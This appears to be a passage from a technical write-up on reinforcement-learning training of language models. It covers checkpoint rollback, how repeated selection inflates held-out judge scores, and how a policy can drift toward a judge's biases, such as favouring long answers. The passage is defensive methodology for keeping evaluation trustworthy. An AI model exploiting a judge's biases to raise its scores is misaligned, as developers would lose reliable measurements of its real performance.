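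Rolling back to the best checkpoint can help even when the reward is accurate. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen models on programming problems with automatic grading. In one 200-step run, the success rate rose from 25% to 81% and then fell almost to zero. Lin then trained a 7-billion-parameter model in ten short stages. Carrying each stage's best checkpoint forward and shortening the next stage accordingly raised the final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2%. With GRPO as the update rule, however, the same approach lowered the final rate from 20.7% to 17.0%, because one of three runs collapsed in its final stage.

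The judge that scores the policies matters more than the rule for deciding which ones to keep. In the driving study, a rule that rolled back to the highest-scoring policy was applied to scores from the training loop's own judge. It kept eight new policies, all worse than the ones they replaced.

### Repeated use wears out the check

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score makes that score too optimistic, because the choice favors checkpoints whose scores were raised by chance. Suppose 40 checkpoints are equally good and the judge accepts half of each one's 300 answers on average. Each measured pass rate then has a standard error of 2.9 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 40 will appear about 6 points better than it is. Using the same prompts every time makes some of the errors cancel when checkpoints are compared, but also gives the developer more chances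 to tune the policy to those prompts.

Lumer and colleagues saw this effect when they used 24 validation tasks to choose among seven sets of instructions. The winning set's gain was 0.202 on those tasks and 0.079 on 500 new ones. It contained many memorised answers, but those came from training topics that the validation tasks didn't share, so they can't easily explain the difference. Averaged over three repeats of the whole process, the gain was 0.213 on the validation tasks and 0.107 on the new ones.

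Scoring each answer three times tripled the number of judge calls but didn't produce gains that carried over better. Repeated scoring reduces random variation in the verdicts, but 24 tasks are still a small sample, so the money would be better spent on more tasks. A developer should also rescore the chosen checkpoint on prompts that weren't used to choose it. In the worked budget, rescoring 300 answers with the strong judge costs $2.25.

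New prompts don't remove the held-out judge's own biases. If it scores long answers higher, choosing the checkpoint it scores highest will favour long answers on any set of prompts. This selection pressure is much weaker than in training, because choosing one checkpoint from 40 conveys at most 5.3 bits of information about the judge's preferences, while training uses 640,000 verdicts. But the pressure accumulates when the same judge's scores also guide the choice of rubric, training settings and next project.

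Reporting only "keep" or "roll back" to the training process slows the leak of information about the held-out judge, because each decision reveals at most one bit. Eventually the developer needs a new held-out judge, and the old one can join the training rotation. This is a reason to leave at least one available family out of the panel or rotation from the start, so that it can serve as an independent check.
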